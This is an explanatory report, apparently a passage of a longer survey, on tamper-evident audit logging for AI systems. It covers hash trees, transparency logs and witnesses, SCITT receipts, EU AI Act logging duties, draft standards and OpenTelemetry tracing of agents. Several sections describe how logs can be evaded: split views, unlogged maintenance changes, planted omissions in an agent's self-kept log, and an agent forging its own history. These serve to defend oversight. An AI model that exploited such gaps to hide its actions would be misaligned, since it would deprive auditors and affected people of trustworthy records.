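A consistency proof shows that a later log contains an earlier one unchanged. Suppose the auditor kept the root from early February, H1-4, when there were four records. The bank now sends H5-8, and the auditor combines it with H1-4 and compares the result with the current root. If the bank had altered, removed or reordered any of the first four records, the two would not match. Other starting points take more hashes. An auditor who had kept the root after three records would need four: H1-2, H5-8 and the hashes of records 3 and 4. H1-2 and the hash of record 3 rebuild the old root, and all four together give the new one. For a log of about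 a million records, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes.

A hash tree has the same weakness as a hash chain, since whoever controls the records can build a new tree from altered ones. But with a tree, the outside check takes so little work that strangers can do it routinely.

### Transparency logs and the witnesses who watch them

The web has used such checks for years. When a browser opens a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to that domain. An authority that makes a mistake or is hacked can issue a certificate for the bank's domain to a fraudster, and the bank may never find out.

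Certificate Transparency exposes these certificates by recording them in public logs built on Merkle trees. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. The bank, or a service it hires, watches the logs for certificates it didn't request. Anyone who holds a signed timestamp can later ask for an inclusion proof, and a log's failure to supply one is evidence against it. Version 2.0 of the protocol has only Experimental status at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, but the first version has been in use for over a decade.

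Certificate logs work because the major browsers reject certificates that lack the logs' timestamps, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless to a fraudster. The logs do not prevent bad certificates. AI systems have no equivalent check, so a change to a prompt template takes effect whether or not anyone logs it.

Transparency logs also depend on people reading the entries. *Transparency Logs*, from Transparency.dev, an open-source project that builds these tools, distinguishes checking whether the operator runs the log correctly from checking whether the entries show wrongdoing. It warns that people can easily do some of the checks and assume they have done them all. In newer systems, some of the work has moved to the user's software. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda notes that this software checks proof that an entry is in the log (an inclusion proof) instead of accepting a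 promise of inclusion.

A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. The bank could show the regulator a log that includes record 5 and show the customer's lawyer one that omits it. Each log would be internally valid, with its own root and correct proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around their auditing mechanisms this way, and they leave the solution to other work.

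One solution is to have independent parties, called witnesses, check each new version of the log. The operator regularly publishes a checkpoint, which is a signed statement of the log's size and root hash. Each witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed for each log and signs a new one only after a consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but it takes several to rule out that the operator is showing different people different versions of the log.

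Suppose auditors accept a checkpoint only if three of five named witnesses have signed it. To maintain two conflicting histories, the bank would need three signatures on each, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. In general, two groups of N witnesses out of M share at least 2N − M members, so N must be more than half of M to guarantee an overlap. Requiring four of five signatures would force the bank to corrupt three witnesses, but the bank then couldn't get a new checkpoint accepted if any two witnesses were offline.

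This assumes that everyone relies on the same five witnesses. A contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project for logging signatures, pointed out that if two people trust entirely different witnesses, the log can show each set of witnesses a different tree and nobody will notice. *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witness signatures, describes how users can check for a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof, but auditors still have to agree on which witnesses to count.

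Witnesses are also scarce. Transparency.dev reports 15 ArmoredWitness devices, which are small dedicated machines held by custodians around the world. One team at Google, TrustFabric, backs the whole network, and the project wants more independent operators. In April 2026 Transparency.dev still described its production witness as in preparation. A bank's auditor can use this infrastructure, but it doesn't yet provide the broad set of independent parties that the arithmetic requires.

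### SCITT, the general design

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the idea of Certificate Transparency from one kind of document to signed statements about any product. The design is called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), after its IETF working group. It came out in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. The worked cases come from software supply chains, but the examples of statements include release approvals and deployment records, so records 3 and 4 of the bank's trail would fit.

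At the bank, the head of model risk would sign the February approval, and the bank would submit it to a transparency service. The service would check the signature and whether the approval meets its published admission rules, then add the signed approval to its log and return a receipt. A confidential approval can stay at the bank, because the signer can sign and register a hash of it instead.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a Proposed Standard from June 2026, defines the receipt. A receipt contains an inclusion proof and the service's signature on the root. The auditor computes a root from the approval and the proof, then checks that the service signed it. The auditor can do this offline, years later, with only the approval, the receipt and the service's public key. The service must prevent records from being altered, deleted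 or reordered, and must show everyone the same sequence.

Microsoft already uses the design commercially, issuing receipts that follow SCITT for signed code through its Signing Transparency Ledger. A companion specification for how software should communicate with a transparency service was not yet final in August 2026, when the IETF listed it as awaiting publication.

Statements in a SCITT log may appear in a different order from the one in which people signed them, so an auditor can't rely on position alone to tell whether an approval came before a release. Birkholz and colleagues leave auditors to decide which services and signers to trust.

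An organisation that writes thousands of records a day may not want to register each one. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes that it keep the log private and send only checkpoints to witnesses. The proposal is an individual draft from August 2026 without IETF endorsement. Its most useful rule is that the organisation must declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a missing checkpoint is a warning.

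Regular checkpoints also limit backdating. If the bank publishes one every hour and somebody adds an approval on 12 March dated 9 March, the new entry will lie beyond the end of the log recorded by the checkpoints in between, so an auditor can see that it was added later. Nobody can backdate an entry without detection by more than the declared interval plus the time the witness takes to respond. Mih also forbids organisations to claim the same protection for entries added since the last witnessed checkpoint.

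### What was running?

A transparency log can prove that a record naming template T8 existed by 17:00 on 9 March, but not that the server was using T8. Machine attestation can provide evidence of what software a server has loaded. Typically, the computer hashes each piece of software as it loads, and protected hardware stores these hashes, called measurements, where later software can't rewrite them. On request, the hardware signs the measurements with a key that never leaves the hardware. A verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the hashes of the expected software.

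The word "attestation" is confusing here because it can mean either signed hardware measurements or a statement that something meets its requirements. Birkholz and colleagues quote an official definition for each. The Attestation events that Ojewale and colleagues define use the second meaning and involve no chip.

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, recommend combining the two techniques for important actions. A record would include evidence of what was running, and a transparency log would then make later changes to the record or the evidence detectable. If no evidence is available, that can be noted in the record. Their proposal is another individual draft, dated 7 September 2026.

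Attestation covers only what the machine measures. A set-up that hashes the operating system and the serving program would miss a prompt template that the program later fetches from a database. The auditor also has to trust the hardware maker and needs a reliable list of expected hashes. For a bank that rents its model, attestation by the provider could still show whether the files behind a model name have changed, which the bank can't determine alone.

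### Events that nobody recorded

If the engineer had switched to T8 through a maintenance tool that didn't log the change, the trail's hashes and signatures would still be valid and the witnesses' checks would still pass. An auditor would wrongly conclude that T7 was live when the customer asked for advice.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that no test of an audited party's signed entries, cryptographic or otherwise, can establish that a forbidden action didn't happen. The party can submit the same entries whether the action never happened or it happened and was left out, and every check on them will give the same result. A breach is easier to prove, because a single authentic record of a forbidden action can be enough when the auditor also has a complete list of what was permitted.

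The paper also cites a preprint in which researchers tested this by introducing 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain over that log flagged none of them, as the theory predicts, while a separate log outside the software flagged all 28. Because the faults were few and planted, the separate log's perfect score is weak evidence of detection rates in practice.

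False records pass just as easily, since registering a statement, like signing it, proves only who made it, as Birkholz and colleagues stress.

The simplest partial remedy for missing records is to number events at their source. If the template system numbers every version in sequence and the trail skips from T8 to T10, the auditor can ask about T9. This catches records lost or removed on the way to the log, but only if the event was numbered, so anyone who might want to hide an event should not control the numbering.

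Another approach is to make each action wait until its record is stored. In the design that *No Decision Without a Record* tests, a program that decides whether an AI agent may act allows the action only after safely storing a record of the decision. In Certificate Transparency, by contrast, the log operator first promises to add an entry and adds it later. Waiting for the record means that the system stops when the log fails, which a bank might accept for template changes but not for customers' questions. An action that bypasses the program, such as one taken with the engineer's maintenance tool, still leaves no record.

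Records can also be made outside the audited system. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's own records can be useful, but can't by themselves give a third party proof that will stand up to a later denial. They want a separate recorder, and records from the services that the agent uses. Figuera's *Notarized Agents* (2026) turns the second idea into a protocol. The service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for what it received, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it to a witnessed log. At the bank, the catalogue of mortgage rates could issue a receipt whenever the assistant looked up a rate. Figuera has measured how fast the cryptography runs, but has not reported a trial with real services.

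An auditor can make a similar comparison today with records that others already keep for their own purposes. If the model provider billed the bank for 412,000 requests in March and the trail holds 409,500, then 2,500 requests are unaccounted for. If the customer saved the assistant's answer, the auditor can hash the text and compare the result with record 6, though a difference of one space would change the hash. These comparisons can reveal false records as well as missing ones, because the other party had no reason to repeat the bank's mistakes or lies.

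Their value depends on how independent the other party is. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators in every role who collude. A more common problem is probably that the other party depends on the organisation being audited. In the bank's case, the rates catalogue belongs to the bank, and the team that runs the "separate" recorder might too. *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026), a draft for logging AI agents, has the platform that governs the agents sign every entry and bars everyone else from submitting any. This keeps an agent from forging its own history, but it doesn't help an auditor who doubts the platform.

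## What do EU law and the draft logging standards require?

So far the bank has kept its audit trail by choice. The EU's 2024 AI Act will make some logging compulsory, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and not before December 2027. The Act names the purposes that logs must serve but prescribes no format. Two technical standards should supply more detail, but both were still drafts in mid-2026. Only one of them includes a data format, in an optional annex.

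Most high-risk systems come under one of two annexes. Annex III lists uses of AI, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices, and covers AI that is a safety component in products regulated by those laws. BankGPT would probably fall under neither, because it explains mortgages and leaves lending decisions to loan officers. If the bank let it score applicants' creditworthiness, Annex III would apply.

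### The logging duties

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or markets it under their own name, from the deployer, who uses it. Article 12 concerns what the provider builds. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant for:

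- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- post-market monitoring, in which the provider checks how the system performs after its release;
- the deployer's own monitoring of the system in use.

The article specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. These logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

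Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or outside witnesses, and its wording does not rule out an ordinary database that an administrator can rewrite. It also covers only automatic recording, which is roughly the technical half of an audit trail. The bank committee's approval and the manager's waiver would fall outside it, although other parts of the Act require providers to document how they manage quality and risk.

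Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do so. According to the software company Flux Point Studios, they must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the system's intended purpose calls for it, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years. A company could therefore lawfully have a detailed description of its system but no logs from more than six months ago. In the mortgage case, the customer complained three months after the conversation, but if the complaint had come in October, a log kept for only six months would already have expired.

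Providers only have to keep logs under their control. A provider that runs the software on its own servers probably holds most of the logs, but it may hold none if the customer runs the software. Auditors should therefore expect to ask both the provider and the customer for logs.

### When the duties apply

High-risk duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the two main dates in the table.

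| High-risk system | Logging duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems whose design changes significantly after the relevant date | The change |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | No date, as long as the design stays the same |

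The last row is a large exemption. Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A vendor that releases a CV-screening program in November 2027 could still be selling it in 2030 with no Article 12 log. Most software changes too often to stay exempt for that long, but someone has to judge whether a change is significant enough to end the exemption. The best evidence would be an audit trail, which the exempt vendor has no duty to keep.

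Rules for products may also become looser. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection, and it can then limit several of the Act's duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19. Most of the Act no longer applies to AI in machinery, but the Commission must add matching requirements, including one on keeping logs, to the machinery rules by August 2028.

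### How a standard fills in the law

According to the Omnibus, the delay is mainly because standards and guidance were late and member states had not set up their authorities in time. Late standards matter because EU product legislation sets out what a product must achieve and leaves European standards bodies to describe a technical way to achieve it. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, to write the standards, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them.

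A draft first goes to enquiry, when national standards bodies comment and vote. After publication, the European Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A listed standard gives a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must presume a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that its logs are good enough. Drafts, and published standards that the Commission has not yet listed, do not give this presumption.

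One standard, EN 18286, has already been through the whole process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

The logging standard is further behind. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date. If the Commission again took three months, providers would have a usable standard around the start of September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems. That is very little time to redesign a logging system, so most providers will have to build from the draft, even though it may change before publication.

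Publication could come sooner. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to make the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026 (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). These include publishing a standard straight after a positive enquiry, without the usual formal vote, and holding some comments over for the next version, which leaves known problems in the first edition.

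### ISO/IEC 24970: how to log

The second standard, ISO/IEC 24970, comes from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that it supplies the technical content for any country, and that the European standard, prEN 18229-1, connects this content to the AI Act and includes the annex that maps its clauses to the law. prEN 18229-1 cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, so some or all of the international standard's content becomes part of the European requirements.

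National bodies voted on the international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. Smith reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. The German standards institute still lists a final draft on the project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, as does StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, so ISO had probably not published the standard by early December 2026. The 2025 draft covers the following:

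| Part | Subject | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 5 | Logging and use of logs | What logs and log entries are, general requirements, technical documentation |
| Clause 6 | Design | Choosing events by risk, traceability, monitoring the logging component itself |
| Clause 7 | Triggers | Operation (errors, unusual inputs, user requests), automated monitoring (attacks, unwanted bias, drift), human oversight |
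| Clause 8 | Information to log | Required and recommended information |
| Clause 9 | Storage and access | Access for third parties, users and providers |
| Annex A | Information model | An example data structure, for information only |

Under clause 6, the organisation must consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. For instance, a system could detect every unusual input, treat only some as relevant, and log those more often during a cyberattack. According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what they need to log until the system is running, and logging has costs and can slow the system down.

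In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under clause 6, log entries "should" carry a timestamp and "should" follow the order of events where that is technically feasible. If there is a timestamp, it "shall" be accurate enough for its purpose. However, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, lists timestamps among the information that clause 8 requires. An auditor needs both the timestamp and the order of events to establish whether a change came before its approval, whether the final text requires them or only recommends them.

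VDE's summary of clause 8 otherwise concentrates on errors: the error code and severity, which operation failed, and whether the system retried or used a fallback. These details will help an engineer investigate a crash, but they will help less with a system that ranks people unfairly, because an unfair ranking produces no error code.

The draft's requirements on tampering are also fairly weak. The organisation must identify what protection its logs need to preserve their integrity and confidentiality, but checks that nobody has altered the data appear only among the things that logging "can include".

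The list of technical documentation in clause 5 may be the most useful part for auditors. The provider has to explain and justify how it decided which events to log, state how accurate its timestamps are, describe what the system does when log storage fills up, and specify the data structures it uses. If the bank had followed this clause, its auditor would at least have received an explanation of what the columns meant.

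### prEN 18229-1: from a risk to a log

Clause 5.1 of the European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, such as a new sensor reading, a fall in accuracy or a change in security status. The definition also includes an expected change that doesn't happen. For example, if the bank schedules a weekly test of BankGPT and the test doesn't run, that is an event, though ordinary software logs easily miss it.

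Clause 5.2 repeats the purposes in Article 12 and requires the provider to decide how much traceability the system needs. CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must have enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is close to what the bank's reviewers wanted to know. The definition does not mention the customer or independent auditors.

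The provider sets the level of traceability by filling in a table of questions about each hazardous situation from its risk analysis. One question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be far longer than six months.

Clause 5.3 covers the choice of events to log and includes a subclause on continually reassessing that choice. Clause 5.4 covers storage, retention, protection and privacy. Clause 5.5 groups the events by purpose: hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring, and monitoring by the deployer. It also sets requirements for how the provider determines which events belong in each group.

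A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects whether the system complies with the law, or that alters its intended purpose. Suppose BankGPT were a high-risk system. If the original assessment had allowed for new prompt templates within certain limits, the switch from T7 to T8 might not count as a substantial modification. It probably would if T8 led the assistant to recommend mortgages when its purpose was only to explain them. The software can log the change, but a person has to decide whether it is substantial, which is presumably why the clause refers to events indicating "potential" modifications.

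Clause 5.6 expands the Act's list for remote biometric identification, with subclauses on the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who review matches. The draft distinguishes looking for one known person in a database from checking a stream of passers-by against a watchlist. It defines operational use as a continuous period during which the system is active and identifying people. A database search for one suspect might last seconds, but a camera at a station could be in a single period of use all day, so the start and end times alone would give little information about any one match.

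Choosing events this way depends on a good risk analysis. The draft's risk terms come from prEN 18228, another JTC 21 standard that was unfinished when the logging draft was circulated.

### An example: screening CVs

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants, which makes it a high-risk system under Annex III. The table applies the draft's terms to one invented risk.

| Step | In this case |
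|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Rank applicants for office jobs, while recruiters decide whom to invite |
| Hazard | The model learned from past hiring decisions to give low scores to career gaps |
| Hazardous situation | People who spent a year or more caring for children or recovering from illness apply |
| Harm | Employers turn them down because of the gap, which may amount to unlawful discrimination |
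| Irreversible? | Largely, once somebody else has the job |
| Control | A monthly comparison of shortlisting rates, with an alert if the ratio falls below 0.8 |
| Events to log | Each application's score, with model version and cut-off; each monthly comparison, or its absence; every change of model or cut-off; every time a recruiter overrides the ranking |

In April 2028, 2,000 people apply to one employer, 400 of them with a long gap. The software shortlists 48 of the 400 (12%) and 480 of the other 1,600 (30%). The ratio is 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.4, so the system writes an entry like this:

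```
time:     2028-04-30T23:00:00Z
event:    shortlist_rate_alert
model:    cv-rank-3.2      cut-off: 70
gap:      48 of 400        others:  480 of 1600
ratio:    0.40             limit:   0.80
```

The alert serves all three purposes in Article 12, since it identifies a risk, informs the vendor's post-market monitoring and warns the employer. But it doesn't explain the difference, so an investigator would check the other logged events and might find that the employer had raised the cut-off from 60 to 70 on 3 April. With the individual scores, the investigator could recalculate the shortlist at the old cut-off and see how much of the difference remained. *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers from the appliedAI Institute, similarly recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, changes by users and any breach of performance targets.

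A rejected applicant is unlikely to know about any of this in April. If a newspaper exposes the problem a year later, logs kept for six months will be gone. Under the draft's test for irreversible harm, the vendor should have kept them longer.

The log will also show that a recruiter accepted the ranking, but it will give little indication of whether the recruiter read the CVs first. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient for this reason. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercises, and proposes a minimum record of how people and the system work together. Recruiters may reasonably dislike having software time how long they look at each CV, and the timing could encourage them to leave CVs open without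 reading them.

### Can anyone compare two compliant logs?

There is a good case for letting each provider choose what to log based on its system's risks, because it can then log a few things well. Article 12 applies to exam scoring, border control and CV screening, and a single list of events long enough for all of them would make each provider keep a large number of useless records. Many of these records would also contain personal data that nobody needed to collect.

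But the provider also decides what its risks are. If the CV vendor had never thought about career gaps, it would have no monthly comparison and no alert, and its log would show no problem. Risk-based logging therefore leaves the least evidence about the risks the provider failed to foresee. Keeping every application's inputs and score would partly address this, since an investigator could run the missing comparison later, but it would mean storing a lot of data about unsuccessful applicants.

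Logs from different vendors are also hard to compare. A second vendor might identify the same risk but monitor the difference in average scores, with an alert at five points. Suppose that in the same month, on the same 2,000 applications, its software gives people with gaps an average of 66 and everyone else 70. The difference is only four points, so the software logs no alert. Both vendors chose their events from a risk analysis and can explain their choice, so both could plausibly comply. But a regulator who counted alerts across the market would conclude that the second product was fairer, when the two might be equally unfair.

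BSI's *AI system logging*, the original proposal for the standard, identifies part of this problem. The undated proposal, on the British Standards Institution's website, responds to a November 2022 draft of the Act. It calls for defined log formats with machine-readable schemas, and suggests publishing these with an open-source software library, not only as a PDF. The proposal followed conversations with AI auditors, who reported trouble agreeing on what metrics meant and passing technical evidence to one another. It describes logging based on actual risks as impossible, and proposes a common format that each provider could extend.

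The drafts have instead become less prescriptive. Risk now determines which events to log, the information model is an optional example, and VDE notes that the ISO/IEC draft imposes no fixed schema. EU lawmakers made a similar change in the Omnibus, which replaced a planned compulsory template for post-market monitoring plans with a voluntary one, due by September 2027, to give providers more flexibility.

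Providers must document their data structures, so an auditor examining one system can translate its logs. But a regulator comparing fifty CV-screening products would need fifty translations. The optional model might still spread if the makers of popular logging software adopt it.

A common format doesn't require a common list of events, so the two sides are less opposed than they look. With a core schema like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose, every high-risk system could use the same field names and still choose its events by risk. A shared format would also have shown at once that the two vendors' measures of bias were measuring different things, though it would not have made them equivalent. To show this, a sector profile for hiring software would have to require logs to name the measure used, much as Article 12 already sets the minimum contents of a biometric log.

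Outsiders who want to press for such changes first have to buy the drafts. DIN sells the European one from 90.50 euros and its edition of the ISO/IEC draft from 105.20 euros. Free previews include the definitions but not the detailed requirements on which events to log. A company will hardly notice the cost, but it might matter to a campaign group or a rejected applicant, who have the most reason to ask for comparable logs. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting, after a complaint about the rules at CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21. Some outside comments do reach the standards bodies. BSI, the British one, invites comments on the European draft by email. Its page for the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows nine, not counting any sent through other countries' standards bodies.

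## How are the actions of AI agents logged and joined across organisations?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and other programs carry them out. BankGPT barely qualifies, since it only answers questions and looks up rates. Suppose the bank also let it arrange property valuations. It might send each job to an agent at a surveying firm, which might ask a third company's agent to book the visit. All three companies would keep logs, each with its own names for the customer and the job, and no log would cover the whole request.

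Permissions are even harder to track than actions. Developers of ordinary software mostly decide in advance what each program may do, but an agent may start with permission to read a calendar, get the user's approval to edit it, pass part of that permission to a second agent, and lose it an hour later. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want auditors to treat authorisation as a state that changes over time. They point out that a traditional log typically records that a payment went through without clearly linking it to the user's request or to anyone's approval.

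### Traces and spans

Engineers solved part of this problem before agents existed. A web shop may use dozens of programs to handle one order, and when orders are slow, engineers need to find out which program is responsible. A trace is a set of linked timing records that follows one request through several programs. Each step is recorded as a span, with a name, a start time, an end time and usually a reference to the span that triggered it. The programs pass the trace's identifier along with the request, often in a web header defined by the Trace Context standard.

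OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains common formats and tools for this kind of data, known as telemetry. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a 2026 guide, shows how a coding assistant's work appears as a tree of spans. An invented trace of BankGPT answering a question about rates would look like this:

```
invoke_agent bankgpt              4.1 s
 ├─ chat base-model               1.2 s
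 ├─ execute_tool get_rates        0.6 s
 └─ chat base-model               2.2 s
```

The model first requested the current rates, the software fetched them, and a second call to the model produced the answer. An engineer can see at once that this second call took more than half the time.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

Traces from different companies are easier to combine if the companies use the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry publishes such names as "semantic conventions". For agents, the main spans are `create_agent`, for setting up an agent, and `invoke_agent`, for one run of it. Model calls have separate spans, usually named `chat`, and each use of a tool has an `execute_tool` span. The table lists the fields from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* that matter most to an auditor.

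| Field | Content | Status of the field |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Kind of step, such as `invoke_agent` | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Company that provides the model | Required |
| `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Which agent ran, and which version | Required only if applicable or available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Which conversation the step belongs to | Required only if available |
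| `gen_ai.request.model` | Model that the software asked for | Required only if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Text sent to the model and its replies | Off unless someone turns it on |

The provider's name is a required field, but it can be wrong. It is only the software's best guess, because a program that appears to call one company's model may reach another's through an intermediary. The request and response model fields can help, since the name in the response is often more specific. In the documentation's examples, a request for "gpt-4" gets an answer from "gpt-4-0613". However, a later OpenTelemetry text, from April 2026, leaves the response model out of the span for remote agents. A company that uses another organisation's agent may therefore have to ask that organisation which model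 answered.

The last row of the table has the largest effect on investigations. By default, the software doesn't capture prompts or tool arguments, because they can contain sensitive data. It records model names, durations and the number of tokens, the units in which models process text. Even with content capture on, the software may let users filter or shorten the messages, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. Leaving out content is a reasonable default for debugging, but if an agent buys a plane ticket, the default trace will show that the booking tool ran for 0.8 seconds without showing the destination, price or class.

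OpenTelemetry gives these conventions the status "Development", which means their names and rules can still change, and they have changed often. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from v1.37 to v1.41, including a new name for the provider field, previously called `gen_ai.system`. Existing tools that follow v1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep producing the old fields by default, so an auditor who searches only for the new name will miss their records.

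Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that release v1.42.0 moved OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions to their own repository in June 2026 so that the group in charge could work at its own pace. The old pages now carry only OpenTelemetry's *Moved* notice. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) found that the new repository had no official release by 21 August and still marked the conventions as Development.

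The data engineers receive from AI software also differs from what the conventions define. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, presented at a May 2026 summit, the Datadog engineer Groves (2026) compared the two. Auditors should ask which version of the conventions each tool follows and check the answer against some real spans.

### Why debugging data falls short as evidence

A company that handles millions of requests usually keeps only a sample of its traces, often a small random share. The conventions list fields that software should fill in at the start of a span because they can help it decide what to keep. If a travel company keeps a random 1% of its traces, an auditor looking into one customer's booking has a 99% chance of finding no trace of it.

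Some companies choose which traces to keep after a request has finished, so that they can keep every trace with an error. This helps engineers more than customers, because an agent can buy the wrong ticket even when every program works correctly and reports success. The trace then looks like any other successful request, so the company may discard it.

Software can also change telemetry on its way to storage. Many companies send their telemetry through the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives, processes and forwards it. Datadog describes Collector functions that rename or transform fields, merge duplicate log entries and remove labels that have too many different values. There are good reasons for these changes, mainly cost and privacy, but a stored span may not match what the agent's software sent. The conventions' fields for agent spans include no signature or hash of an earlier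 record to reveal later changes.

In a November post, OpenTelemetry (2026) warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. This ambiguity is a nuisance for an engineer, but it makes the record unusable for an auditor who has to establish that an agent did not do something.

A company can fix some of this by switching off sampling for important actions, capturing content and sending copies to a tamper-evident log. The trace would still have no field for the user who asked for the action or the permission that allowed it. Telemetry is more useful as a check on other evidence. For instance, an agent's operator who invents a record of a model call would also have to invent a believable duration and token count, which might not match the model provider's bill.

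### What the Model Context Protocol leaves open

Many agents use external tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. A client in the agent's application sends requests to a server, which offers tools such as flight search.

The November 2025 version of MCP lets a server send log messages to the client at eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency", and lets the client set the minimum level it receives. It also recommends that clients log tool use for auditing. But it doesn't specify what an audit entry should contain, how long to keep it or how to protect it from tampering. Servers don't have to send log messages, and a server that sold someone the wrong ticket without a technical fault would have no error to report.

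MCP messages have a general metadata field, in which software can pass on a trace identifier. OpenTelemetry defines common names for tracing MCP calls. It added them in v1.39, according to Greptime, and moved them in June 2026 along with its other AI conventions. They also have Development status. MCP identifies its versions by date, and in the 2025 versions the client and server agree on one when they connect. An auditor should therefore note which version was in use before drawing conclusions from a missing log message.

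### Four kinds of record

Several engineers have taken proposals for agent records to the IETF, the internet standards body. According to slides for the IETF 125 meeting in March 2026, the IETF had no standard for agent conversation records that different vendors could share. The proposals so far are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which carry no IETF endorsement. A draft expires after at most six months unless a new version replaces it, and each carries a warning against citing it as anything other than work in progress. Authors may write "Standards Track" at the top of a draft, but this only indicates the status they hope it will reach.

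The most complete design is a draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, dated 7 September 2026 and expiring on 11 March 2027. They observe that people give agents instructions and approvals, and that agents in turn call tools, services and other agents. An auditor has to connect these two kinds of interaction, and the draft proposes four kinds of record for this.

| Record | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and refusals, as well as conversations between agents |
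| Action | What an agent did to another system, such as creating a calendar entry |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what, and with which limits |
| Authorisation transition | How a permission changed, from what to what, and what triggered the change |

All records from one request share a trace identifier, and each record points to the event that led to it. Action records name both the agent that acted and the person it acted for. The identifiers travel with the request, in web headers or inside an access token, a credential that shows a service what its holder may do. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider Trace Context a possible basis, but it would need extending to cover identity, delegation and authorisation. Nobody joins the records centrally, and they can be joined only if every company passes on the same identifiers and keeps its records.

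The design also calls for a record at the boundary where the action takes effect. When an agent adds a meeting to a calendar, the calendar service records the request it received rather than the agent's description of it. If the agent's log shows only that it read the calendar, the two records will not match.

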